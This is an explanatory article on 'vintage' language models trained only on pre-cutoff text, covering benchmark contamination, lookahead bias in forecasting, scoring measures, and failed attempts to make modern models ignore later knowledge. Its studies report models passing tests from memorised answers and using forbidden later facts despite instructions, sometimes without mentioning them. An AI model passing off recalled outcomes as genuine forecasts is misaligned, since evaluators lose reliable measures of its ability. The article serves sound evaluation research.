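# Language models trained only on old text as tests of generalization and forecasting

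## Why a model's training cutoff matters for testing it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. The collection should contain no text written after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff. A commercial model's cutoff is usually in the recent past and reflects when its developers stopped collecting text. Developers of a vintage language model deliberately choose an earlier cutoff and train the model from scratch only on text from before, say, 1913 or 1931.

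When a present-day model answers a question correctly, it may have worked out the answer or read it in its training text, and the answer looks the same either way. A vintage model whose training text ends in 1930 has read no histories of the Second World War. If it still gets something right about the 1940s, recall seems a poor explanation, and how it reached the answer is more interesting.

### How a model comes to have read the answer

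Developers usually train a model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole text collection, which produces a base model. A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. In the second stage, instruction training, developers train the base model further on sample requests and replies, and often on graded outputs, until it answers questions and follows requests. Either stage can expose the model to the answer to a test question. *Large Language Models*, by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), therefore counts all text from both stages as training data when it works out what makes a test of prediction valid.

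A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in public software projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about these tasks. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Google's did so from little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

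Deleting exact copies of test questions from a model's training data can leave reworded versions behind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set. The best of the standard filters they tried removed 6.5% of these duplicates. When they mixed such duplicates into further training at the rate they estimated for real data, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy also rose on questions that had no duplicate in the mix.

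With forecasts, the corresponding error is lookahead bias, which means crediting a model with foresight when its training data already contained the outcome. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the rise, but no news, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If the same model read the Kodak headline as favourable, counting that as a successful forecast would therefore be very weak evidence that it understands corporate finance.

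Lookahead can account for only a small part of a score. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses a family of small models, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, to compare two ways of predicting stock returns from headlines. The return associated with the signal was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with models whose data stopped before the year in question, and 33.0 with the latest model applied to every year. So about a seventh of the larger figure came from using a model with later data. Measuring that fraction required the dated models, and it may differ for other tasks.

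Sarkar and Vafa (2024), who drew attention to the problem in finance, proposed fixing it by using models trained only on text from before the period under study. They added that the text should be free of survivorship bias, meaning that later events should not have determined which documents survived.

### Two measures: bits per byte and the Brier score

Much of the work on vintage models asks how surprising a text is to a model, and the usual unit is bits per byte. The model assigns a probability to each successive token of the text. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's cost in nats, and the costs add up over the passage to its negative log-likelihood (NLL). Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Dividing by the number of bytes, which in plain English is about the number of characters, makes long and short texts comparable:

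$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{NLL in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) score one-line descriptions of historical events in bits per byte, which is the model's total loss in nats divided by the product of ln 2 (about 0.693) and the number of bytes. A 100-byte sentence with a loss of 69.3 nats scores 69.3 / (0.693 × 100) = 1.0 bit per byte. Another sentence of the same length with a loss of 104 nats scores 1.5, which means the model gave it a lower probability. If the training data contains no text from after the cutoff, events from after that date should score higher than events from before it.

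Bits per byte depends partly on how a model cuts text into tokens, although *The Pile* (2021), a paper that introduced a widely used training collection, recommended it on the grounds that it does not. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) considered models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. A neutral measure would score these models equally, but their bits per byte varies with the vocabulary, and the best score on English web text comes at about 24,000 distinct tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found only weak correlations between bits per byte and task performance among trained models with different tokenizers. A small gap between two different models is therefore weak evidence about which is better. Comparing a single model's scores on events of 1920 and of 1950 is safer, because the vocabulary stays the same.

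Forecasts need a different measure, such as the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes it as the mean squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster gave and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that does not has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, which average to a score of 0.065. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

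The measure comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) summed the error over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores are twice the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. In his worked example, it rains on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scores 0.19 (0.095 in the modern form). Brier compares this with forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which requires no skill at telling one day from another and scores 0.42 (0.21 in the modern form). The comparison matters as much as the score, because a forecaster in a desert could beat both numbers by never predicting rain.

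### Evans's proposal

The term "vintage" for such models comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans, whose short talk *Vintage Large Language Models* describes possible uses for them. His easiest case is a model trained only on text up to 2019. One could ask it to forecast events through 2024 and score its answers immediately, because the outcomes are already known. Financial modelers call this backtesting, which means running a method on past data as if the date were earlier. Evans is more interested in giving the model early evidence of the pandemic and asking it to forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong, than in whether it would have foreseen the pandemic itself.

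A model with a training cutoff of 1989 could be tested on whether it can reinvent ideas that later proved good, perhaps with search tools and room for long reasoning. Evans lists the web, quantum computing, blockchains, transformers (the design behind today's language models) and behavioral economics. A cutoff of 1600 would come before Newton's laws, probability theory and the theory of evolution. Evans notes that these older ideas may be simpler than the recent ones but still very hard to reach from what people knew in 1600.

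Training a base model teaches it to imitate text, whether true or false, so anyone who wants a system that forecasts well or proposes sound theories needs examples of good work to train and grade it on. Human judges can provide these examples, but people find it hard to judge a scientific proposal that nobody has tested. A program can provide them in a game such as Go, where the rules determine who won. History also provides many examples, because we know which forecasts came true and which ideas lasted.

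Evans also concedes that no model can be entirely free of information from after its cutoff, because what libraries and archives keep depends on what later people cared about. Evans calls this "a shadow of the future on past data." Mendel's notes on pea plants from the 1860s, for example, survive in many copies because geneticists later found them important. A model trained on the surviving record of that decade would encounter Mendel's work more often than a reader of the time did, even if every document were correctly dated. Sarkar and Vafa raise the same concern about survivorship bias. Evans thinks leakage can be low enough for the exercise to be worthwhile, which seems reasonable, but it means that models can only be more or less clean.

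### The argument and its four conditions

Evans does not lay the reasoning out as premises. Written that way, it looks like this:

1. The training data contain nothing from after the cutoff.
2. Instruction training adds nothing from after the cutoff.
3. The question, along with anything supplied with it, does not give away the answer.
4. The answer is hard to guess.

If all four hold and the model succeeds, it has generalized from its training text to something that text did not contain.

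Vintage models are built to keep test material out of the training data. In Ludwig and colleagues' formal version of this condition, a model's average error on a researcher's sample is a fair estimate of its error on the wider population as long as one extra term equals zero. That term grows when the texts in the sample were more likely than others to have been in the training data and the model does well on them. A cutoff that really holds removes the term, because no later document can have been in the training data. Whether the cutoff holds depends on how accurately the documents were sorted by date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call vintage models "contamination-free by construction" in *Introducing talkie*, but the same announcement shows their model, with a cutoff at the end of 1930, naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

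The need for clean instruction data is easier to overlook. A base model trained only on old text can still learn modern information when someone trains it to converse, because ready-made collections of requests and replies are modern. Levine and colleagues wrote their own from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books, to avoid bringing in later knowledge and later ideas of how an assistant should talk. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts is not enough, since word choice also carries information about the period.

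A question can give away its answer in ways unrelated to the model's training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. A tester in 2025 who keeps only questions with known answers will keep this one, because she died in 2022. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without considering her health. A vintage model cannot make that deduction if it has no information about the testing date, but a question's wording can still reveal later events to it. For example, asking a 1930 model who won the Second World War reveals that the war happened.

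A model can beat chance on questions about past events without having read about the outcomes, so its score has to be compared with those of models whose training data ended before the events, answering the same questions. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth in it had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter as likelier to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. A model whose data stopped in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, none of which it could have read about, and 0.64 on the full set from 2000. Its advantage over guessing apparently came from general expectations about dates and eras. On a second question, whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered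 interest rates on a given date, models with no access to the outcome reached 0.79, though on only 31 decisions, and the researchers do not know how.

### What "generalization" could mean

Even when all four conditions hold, saying that a model "generalized" is imprecise, because the word covers achievements of very different difficulty. The easiest is interpolation, where the new case falls among cases the model has read about. A model that has read forty years of harvest reports and gives a sensible estimate for the forty-first has more or less interpolated. Recombination, which puts known parts together in a new way, is harder. For example, a blockchain uses digital signatures and hash functions, and cryptographers had both before 1989, so a model with that cutoff could in principle assemble much of the idea from parts it had. The hardest is forming a new concept that doesn't appear in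 the earlier text even in pieces.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly divides machine creativity into three tiers, interpolation, extrapolation and invention, as reported in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026). He told Semafor that true creativity means coming up with a genuinely new concept, and gave Einstein's relativity as the test case. The boundaries between the tiers are hard to draw in practice, because historians can usually find precursors for any idea, and someone who looks hard enough can redescribe most inventions as recombinations.

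Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. These gains can be mistaken for broader generalization because the model has learned more than the particular answers, though perhaps only patterns specific to one test. If the conditions hold, a correct answer from a vintage model rules out recall, but telling which kind of generalization produced it requires checking how close the old text already came to that answer.

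### How a possible leak weakens the evidence

Nobody can be certain that a vintage model's training data contains no later text, so it helps to work out how much a small doubt weakens a success as evidence. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model with the relevant ability passes a test half the time, and a model without it passes 1% of the time by luck. If the answer has leaked into the training data, suppose either model passes 90% of the time. The strength of a success as evidence is the probability that an able model passes divided by the probability that an unable one does.

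With no chance of a leak, the able model succeeds with probability 0.5 and the unable one with probability 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. With a 10% chance of a leak, the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1.

| Chance that the answer leaked | Success if able | Success if unable | Success favours ability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.010 | 50 to 1 |
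| 1% | 0.504 | 0.019 | about 27 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.540 | 0.099 | about 5.5 to 1 |

Even a 1% chance that the answer leaked into the training data nearly halves the strength of the evidence from a model's success. This is almost entirely because a leak makes success more likely for a model without the ability, which would otherwise have only a 1% chance of succeeding by luck. For a sceptic who began at 10 to 1 against the ability, success on a test that certainly has no leak raises its probability to 83%. If there is a 10% chance of a leak, success raises it to only 35%.

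The same arithmetic shows why an answer must be hard to guess. If a model without the ability could guess right 20% of the time, a success on a clean test would favour ability by only 2.5 to 1, and a 10% chance of a leak would lower that to 2 to 1. Years of work on cleaning the corpus would therefore strengthen the evidence very little. On the original figures, a failure counts against ability by about 2 to 1 whether or not there is a 10% chance of a leak, so suspicion of a leak is no reason to discount a failure.

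A leak can also be partial, since a model may have read something that hints at an outcome without stating it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate how this affects a Brier score, assuming that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the truth. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its original size, and the squared error to (1 − *w*)². If a forecast made without leaked information gives 0.4 to an event that then happens, its squared error is 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, cuts the squared error to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the outcome would bring.

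Asking more questions strengthens the evidence of ability if each question has its own separate chance of having leaked. Two successes that each favour ability by 5.5 to 1 together favour it by about 30 to 1. But leaks tend to share a cause, such as one misdated encyclopedia. If a single 10% chance of a leak covers both questions, an able model answers both correctly with probability 0.306 and an unable one with probability 0.081, which favours ability by less than 4 to 1. In that case, the second success weakens the case for ability, because a run of correct answers is more typical of a leak than of an ability that works half the time.

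Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that when a model's cutoff falls after some of the events in a backtest, forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to determine how much of its score comes from leakage, however many questions one asks. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff does not settle it either. Four of five leading models did better on older questions than on newer ones, even though all the questions resolved after the models' cutoffs. The likely reason is that a model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, but an auditor would take the pattern for leakage. Separating leakage from legitimate information requires evidence beyond the scores, such as a comparison model known to be free of leakage. Zhang and Stadie doubt that one can train such a model for this purpose, because a model with a cutoff early enough to predate every question would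 be too outdated to stand in for the modern model under test.

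## Can a modern model be told to forget?

Training a vintage model is expensive. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 50 trillion words of text and more than $200 million, and the vintage models that researchers can afford are much weaker than commercial ones. Many economists and historians have therefore tried to get the same result from an existing model. The simplest method is to add an instruction such as "use only information from before 2010". Other methods are to remove names and dates from the question, or to train the model further so that it writes like an old book or keeps to a cutoff date. In every case the answer was already in the model's training data, which violates the first of the four conditions, and researchers hope the model will behave as if it had not been there.

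### Why the answers cannot settle it

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, argue that nobody can confirm this hope by looking at the model's forecasts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model could have predicted, at a date *t* in 2010, that US growth would exceed 2.5% in a later quarter. The ideal experiment uses a model trained only on text up to *t*. If θ*ₜ* stands for that model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), *Qₜ* for the question and δ for the rule that picks the model's highest-scoring answer, the researcher wants

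$$Y_t^{*} = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t)$$

But nobody has trained that model. The researcher has a modern one, with parameters θ that reflect text from after *t* as well, and can only add an instruction *P*:

$$Y(P) = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t, P)$$

Telling a modern model to forget what it learned from later text changes its input but not its weights. The experiment works only if the researcher can infer from the modern model's answers how a model trained only on old text would have answered.

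Suppose growth did exceed 2.5%, and the modern model answers "yes". If the instruction worked, the earlier model would also have answered "yes". If the modern model instead used the published figure, the earlier model could have answered either way. A "no" is also ambiguous. It could be a genuine forecast that turned out wrong, or the model could be using its training data about the period to imitate a forecaster of 2010. The researcher therefore can't infer the earlier model's answer from the modern model's, which makes the earlier model's answer what statisticians call non-identified. Trying more wordings of the instruction does not help, because the same explanations fit any set of outputs.

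Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the constrained answers carry no information about the ideal forecast. That is true if one assumes nothing about how often instructions work. With the made-up figures from the table of leaks above, an instruction that always fails means a 100% chance of a leak, so a success is equally likely with or without ability and is no evidence of it. If the researcher somehow knew that the instruction worked on half the questions, a success would be about 1.5 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it. Failures also lose their value as evidence, because a model asked to act ignorant may fail by complying, whereas an ordinary leak gives no reason to discount a failure.

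The argument also applies to a model fine-tuned to forget. Without examining the parameters, an outsider cannot tell whether the model has lost the information or learned to hide it. Finance studies often add a small sample of questions from after the real cutoff as a robustness check, but this doesn't help much, because a small sample can easily miss a large difference in accuracy between the two periods.

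### Telling the model what date it is

It is easier to measure how much a model remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 on every trading day from 1990, giving it only the date. Its average error was 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.9% for days after it. It recalled monthly unemployment rates with an average error of 0.03 percentage points. When they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% of the time for days after it.

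They then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for quarterly growth. When the instruction was only in the system prompt (the instructions a developer sets before a conversation), the model correctly said whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. When the instruction was also in the user's message, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and was right on 9 of the other 13. The same instruction therefore looks useless or fairly effective depending on where it appears. The refusals are not evidence of forgetting, since the model gave nearly all of the same figures when the instruction was only in the system prompt.

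Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether Llama 2 could ignore later events when told to. They gave it the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They told it to consider only information up to the call and asked for the company's risks in 2020. "COVID-19", a name that did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction, so the instruction removed less than half of these leaks. Some mentions of "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" were probably leaks too, although a forecaster could name those risks without hindsight. These terms appeared in 8.0% of the risks for 2020 but only 2.2% of those for 2019, which they generated in the same way from calls a year earlier.

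Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives, on the assumption that very close races are unpredictable. They gave Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races from 2014 to 2022 and told it to use only information from before election day. Even where the margin was between 0.5% and 2%, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Biographies collected after the vote may contain hints about who won, so perhaps not all of this accuracy came from the model's memory, a problem the "COVID-19" result doesn't have.

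Telling a model to forget something works best when the question is directly about that thing. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports a success rate of about 82.5% on questions such as who is president, and about 70% on words whose meaning has changed. The rate fell to 19.2% when the question was about something else that the event to be forgotten had affected. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

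Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the best results from prompting alone in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall, in one short sentence, a relevant fact with its year. On a filtered set of the same causal questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead lowered it to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. On 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards, the method raised Llama 3.3's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%.

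These are real gains in controlling what a model writes, but the historical test shows that this is far from making the model ignorant. The model had to say whether a named event had ever occurred, and the correct answer was "No" if its assigned cutoff came before the event. Asai and colleagues kept only events whose year the model knew. A reader in 1780 who was asked about the Battle of Waterloo could only say that they had never heard of it. But a modern model can confidently answer "No" by comparing 1815 with its assigned date, so it may well pass the test by using the knowledge it is supposed to lack.

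Other researchers train the model to disregard facts from after the cutoff. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) first found that models leak less later knowledge when given an explicit rule ("use only information available before…") than when told to "assume today is…", and that either instruction works better before the question than after it. They then had a stronger model write critiques of sample answers, pointing out which facts came after the cutoff, and fine-tuned two small models on the critiques. Leakage fell by 41.89 percentage points in one and 37.79 in the other. However, on questions with a single outcome, their measure counts any answer that matches what happened as a leak, even if the model forecast it without later knowledge, so a low score can't show that a model is fit for testing foresight.

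Forecasting is the hardest case, because a model can use what it knows without mentioning it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Every model's training cutoff fell after 201 of the questions had resolved and before the other 276 did. The models were told to use no information from after January 1, 2023. If they had complied, their Brier scores should have been about equal on the two sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

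Zhang and Stadie warn that older questions can be easier for legitimate reasons, but Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against that explanation here. Human forecasters found the sets almost equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. Two models with different cutoffs also answered the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions newer than both cutoffs, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lead on the 2024 questions is difficult to explain without leakage.

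Reasoning models had the larger remaining gap, 0.086 against 0.064 for the others, although an audit found no forbidden reference in 98.8% of their written reasoning. This is compatible with their success on questions like the one about the Olympics, because the two studies measure different things. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* scores whether the model switches to the answer that fits the date, while Li and colleagues score whether its probabilities remain suspiciously good. A model can improve on the first measure without improving on the second.

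### Finding leaks that the answers hide

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a model follows an instruction to ignore later knowledge, without having to know how accurate an honest forecast would be. One prompt tells the model to use nothing from after May 15, 2002, except three statistics it supplies: an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. It gives the date as May 15, 2005 and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same statistics and restriction but gives the date as February 15, 2030. A model that used only the three numbers and what it knew up to 2002 would have little reason to answer the two prompts differently.

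They repeated this with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. They asked for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth, and drew 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed for all three variables, meaning that the real and fake dates produced different distributions of forecasts, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one, usually because the real date led them to treat the same figures as the start of a recession.

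A second version moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, as economists normally do for such forecasts. The models failed this too, though here a difference could also come from legitimate knowledge of recent conditions. But at least one answer clearly used later information, because Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the sharp drop in oil prices in "late 2008 and early 2009".

A model might fail the test simply because it reacts to the year 2030. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev allowed knowledge up to August 2025 and varied the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts changed, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but in most cases the changes were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model could use forbidden knowledge under both dates and give matching answers.

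Economists at the Federal Reserve looked for leakage in a model's mistakes. As Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, point out, an accurate forecast may just be a good one, but an error in recalling this quarter's growth should have nothing to do with next quarter's surprise. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for each quarter, told it to use no later information, and defined

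$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - F_{t,t+1}$$

Here *y* is published growth, *ŷ* is the model's estimate, and *F* is what professional forecasters expected for the next quarter. The first quantity is the recall error and the second is the surprise. If the model follows the instruction to forget, the two should be unrelated.

Crane and colleagues found no relation when they regressed the error on the surprise alone. After controlling for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectation, they found a relation in each of two shorter periods. A surprise of one percentage point was associated with an estimate for the previous quarter that was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, excluding 2020. Over the full sample, which includes 2020, they found no relation even with the controls. The extreme swings of that year may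 have obscured it, but a result that depends this much on the specification is weak evidence, and they call it preliminary and "not decisive".

Crane and colleagues' finding about revised data is firmer. Statistical agencies publish a first figure for growth and later revise it. When the researchers asked the model for first figures, this time without restricting what it could use, its estimates behaved like a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the first figure and one third on the revised one. A model that mixes the two figures this way could avoid any mention of later events and still base its forecast on numbers that nobody had at the time.

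### Hiding names and dates

Masking changes the question instead of the model, replacing company names, places, numbers and dates with neutral labels to keep the model from connecting the text to anything it remembers. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. Removing product names as well lowered this to 61%. In another 1,000 calls with the years and months removed, GPT-4's guesses at the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual year.

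Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a procedure that also removed numbers and places. GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript full of phrases such as "our adjusted EPS of number_e increased". Across the sample, it identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the exact quarter 93% of the time. It did worse with less famous companies, identifying 66% of calls by large firms, 41% by medium-sized ones and 31% by small ones.

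Masked companies are harder to identify from short texts. From a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right firm 7.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 1.4% of the time, but always naming the company most often in the news would be right 7.0% of the time, so the text helped the model very little. A model can also identify a firm without recalling what happened to it later. When GPT-4o read a month of masked headlines at a time, it named the firm in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% of cases from after it, when it had no outcomes to remember.

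Some evidence favours masking. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite work in which masked text gave similar sentiment scores to the original and predicted returns about as well. In another study they cite, anonymous headlines gave better forecasts than the originals even inside the training period, apparently because a famous name distracts the model. Still, a model that can't identify the company may be able to infer the year from a description of business conditions. Heavier masking can also remove context the model needs. Sarkar and Vafa note that "slow and steady" can mean different things for a manufacturer and a technology firm, so a model needs to know the industry to interpret the phrase.

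### Changing the model

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared prompting with further training on old text. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914 in the same style, and a separate program estimated when each continuation had been written. The program dated most of them to the twenty-first century. On a scale where 0 means the estimated dates are distributed like those of the real books, GPT-4o scored 0.310 when given one sample passage and 0.350 when given twenty, so the extra samples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880–1914, scored 0.006. GPT-4o-mini, after fine-tuning on about two thousand passages, scored 0.002.

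The fine-tuned modern model scored as more authentic on that measure than the model trained on no modern text, which suggests that the measure mostly detects style. Underwood and colleagues therefore tried a harder test with expert readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned the model on these passages at a total cost of $29.50. Readers then saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They picked the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, and the two unmodified models' 14% between them. If the imitation had been perfect, readers would have picked the real answer and the fine-tuned model's about equally often.

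Fine-tuning a modern model on old text adds period style but does nothing specifically to remove what it knows about later discoveries such as vitamins. Machine unlearning, which researchers developed mostly for privacy and safety, tries to remove the influence of certain documents or concepts from a trained model. Li and colleagues leave open whether this would work better than instructions. Underwood and colleagues doubt that it would be easier than training a new model, because it would have to erase a whole social context. A backtest over many dates would also need a different version of the model for each date. Much of what a modern model knows about 1910 comes from books written later, so it isn't obvious what to delete.

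To overcome Lopez-Lira and colleagues' objection, researchers would need evidence from an unlearned model's parameters as well as from its answers. Comparing it with a vintage model of similar ability and the same cutoff would also help, but anyone who has such a vintage model has little need for the unlearned one.

Evans suggests training one model on everything up to the present, with a date on every document, and then prompting it for a particular date. This addresses a likely cause of the failures above. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that instructions may fail partly because some training text has no dates, and Crane and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models mix first and revised figures. But a model trained on dated text still learns from all periods with a single set of parameters, and Evans concedes that it would not be a true vintage model because later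 knowledge could contaminate its answers. Training it from scratch would also be expensive, though one training run would serve every date. Evans sees it as a helper to which a true vintage model could hand certain tasks.

### Uses for which these methods may suffice

Prompting or fine-tuning a modern model may be good enough if only the wording of the output matters. Underwood and colleagues suggest fine-tuning when the aim is to avoid a jarring style. A historical character in a game or classroom exercise set in 1914 should not mention Twitter, but it doesn't matter whether the model's training data did. Asai and colleagues' prompts or Ding and colleagues' training would reduce such slips but not eliminate them.

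For research tasks, Lopez-Lira and colleagues propose asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer usually wouldn't change if the task is to extract the names and reported figures from a 2007 document, count its words or detect its language, so a modern model can do these tasks without being told to forget. The answer would change if the task is to make a forecast or rate how optimistic an article is. Some tasks are less obvious, such as listing the risks in a 2007 earnings call. This looks like extraction, but a model that has read about 2008 has information about which risks turned out to matter.

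## Historical corpora and the models trained on them

Forecasting without hindsight requires a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Builders start with scans of old books and newspapers, which optical character recognition (OCR) software turns into text. They then date each document, discard anything from after the cutoff and clean up the rest. Next they train a tokenizer, which sets the words and word pieces the model will work with, and then the base model. If they want a model that can hold a conversation, they finish with instruction training. Commercial developers go through similar steps, but they have vastly more text, and most of it was digital from the start.

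### Where the old text comes from

Much of the English text comes from Harvard Library, which took part in the Google Books scanning project from 2006. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from the library, containing 242 billion tokens. The scanned collection covers more than 250 languages, so a model of English can use only part of it. Luo and colleagues kept 52.7 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, which make up 97.7% of the training text for their model, TypewriterLM.

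Another 1.7% comes from books at the British Library. The remaining 0.6% or so is parliamentary debates, papers of the Royal Society, trials at the Old Bailey (London's main criminal court) and a few small collections of fiction, dialogue and pamphlets. Luo and colleagues added these for variety but did not study how the mixture affects the model, and such small amounts probably have little effect. The Harvard books lean towards American publications and the smaller sources are British, so the rest of the English-speaking world is largely missing.

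Most of the text also dates from between 1800 and 1900, so a model trained on it was trained on much less material about the years just before the First World War than a cutoff of 1913 suggests. Its answer to a question about the prospects for 1914 would rest mainly on Victorian material.

Levine and colleagues gathered a broader mix of text for their model, talkie-1930, including newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. They used only English text because they wanted to check the sources themselves. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Using one of Evans's later cutoffs, such as 1989, would mean dealing with a lot of text that is still in copyright. Luo and colleagues have released TypewriterLM's corpus, so outsiders can search it. In late May 2026, the talkie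 page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed three models and no public dataset.

Newspapers are harder to process than books because a page holds many articles in several columns. American Stories, a large collection of historical US newspapers, was built with custom software that finds the layout of each page and reads the text, according to Luo and colleagues. Sarkar, one of the two researchers who tested Llama 2 on earnings calls, used the collection to train StoriesLM, a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. The models have only 110 million parameters each and are encoders, which represent text for tasks such as classification and are not designed to write it.

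Builders of models in other languages have less text to draw on. Kocur (2026) reports in *Wieszcz-XIX* that the existing annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about a million words, enough for a model of perhaps a hundred thousand parameters. Kocur assembled 3.1 billion words (6.75 billion tokens) of text dating from 1800 to 1918. Most of the documents are periodical issues from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. A much smaller number are literary works from Wolne Lektury, a free online library.

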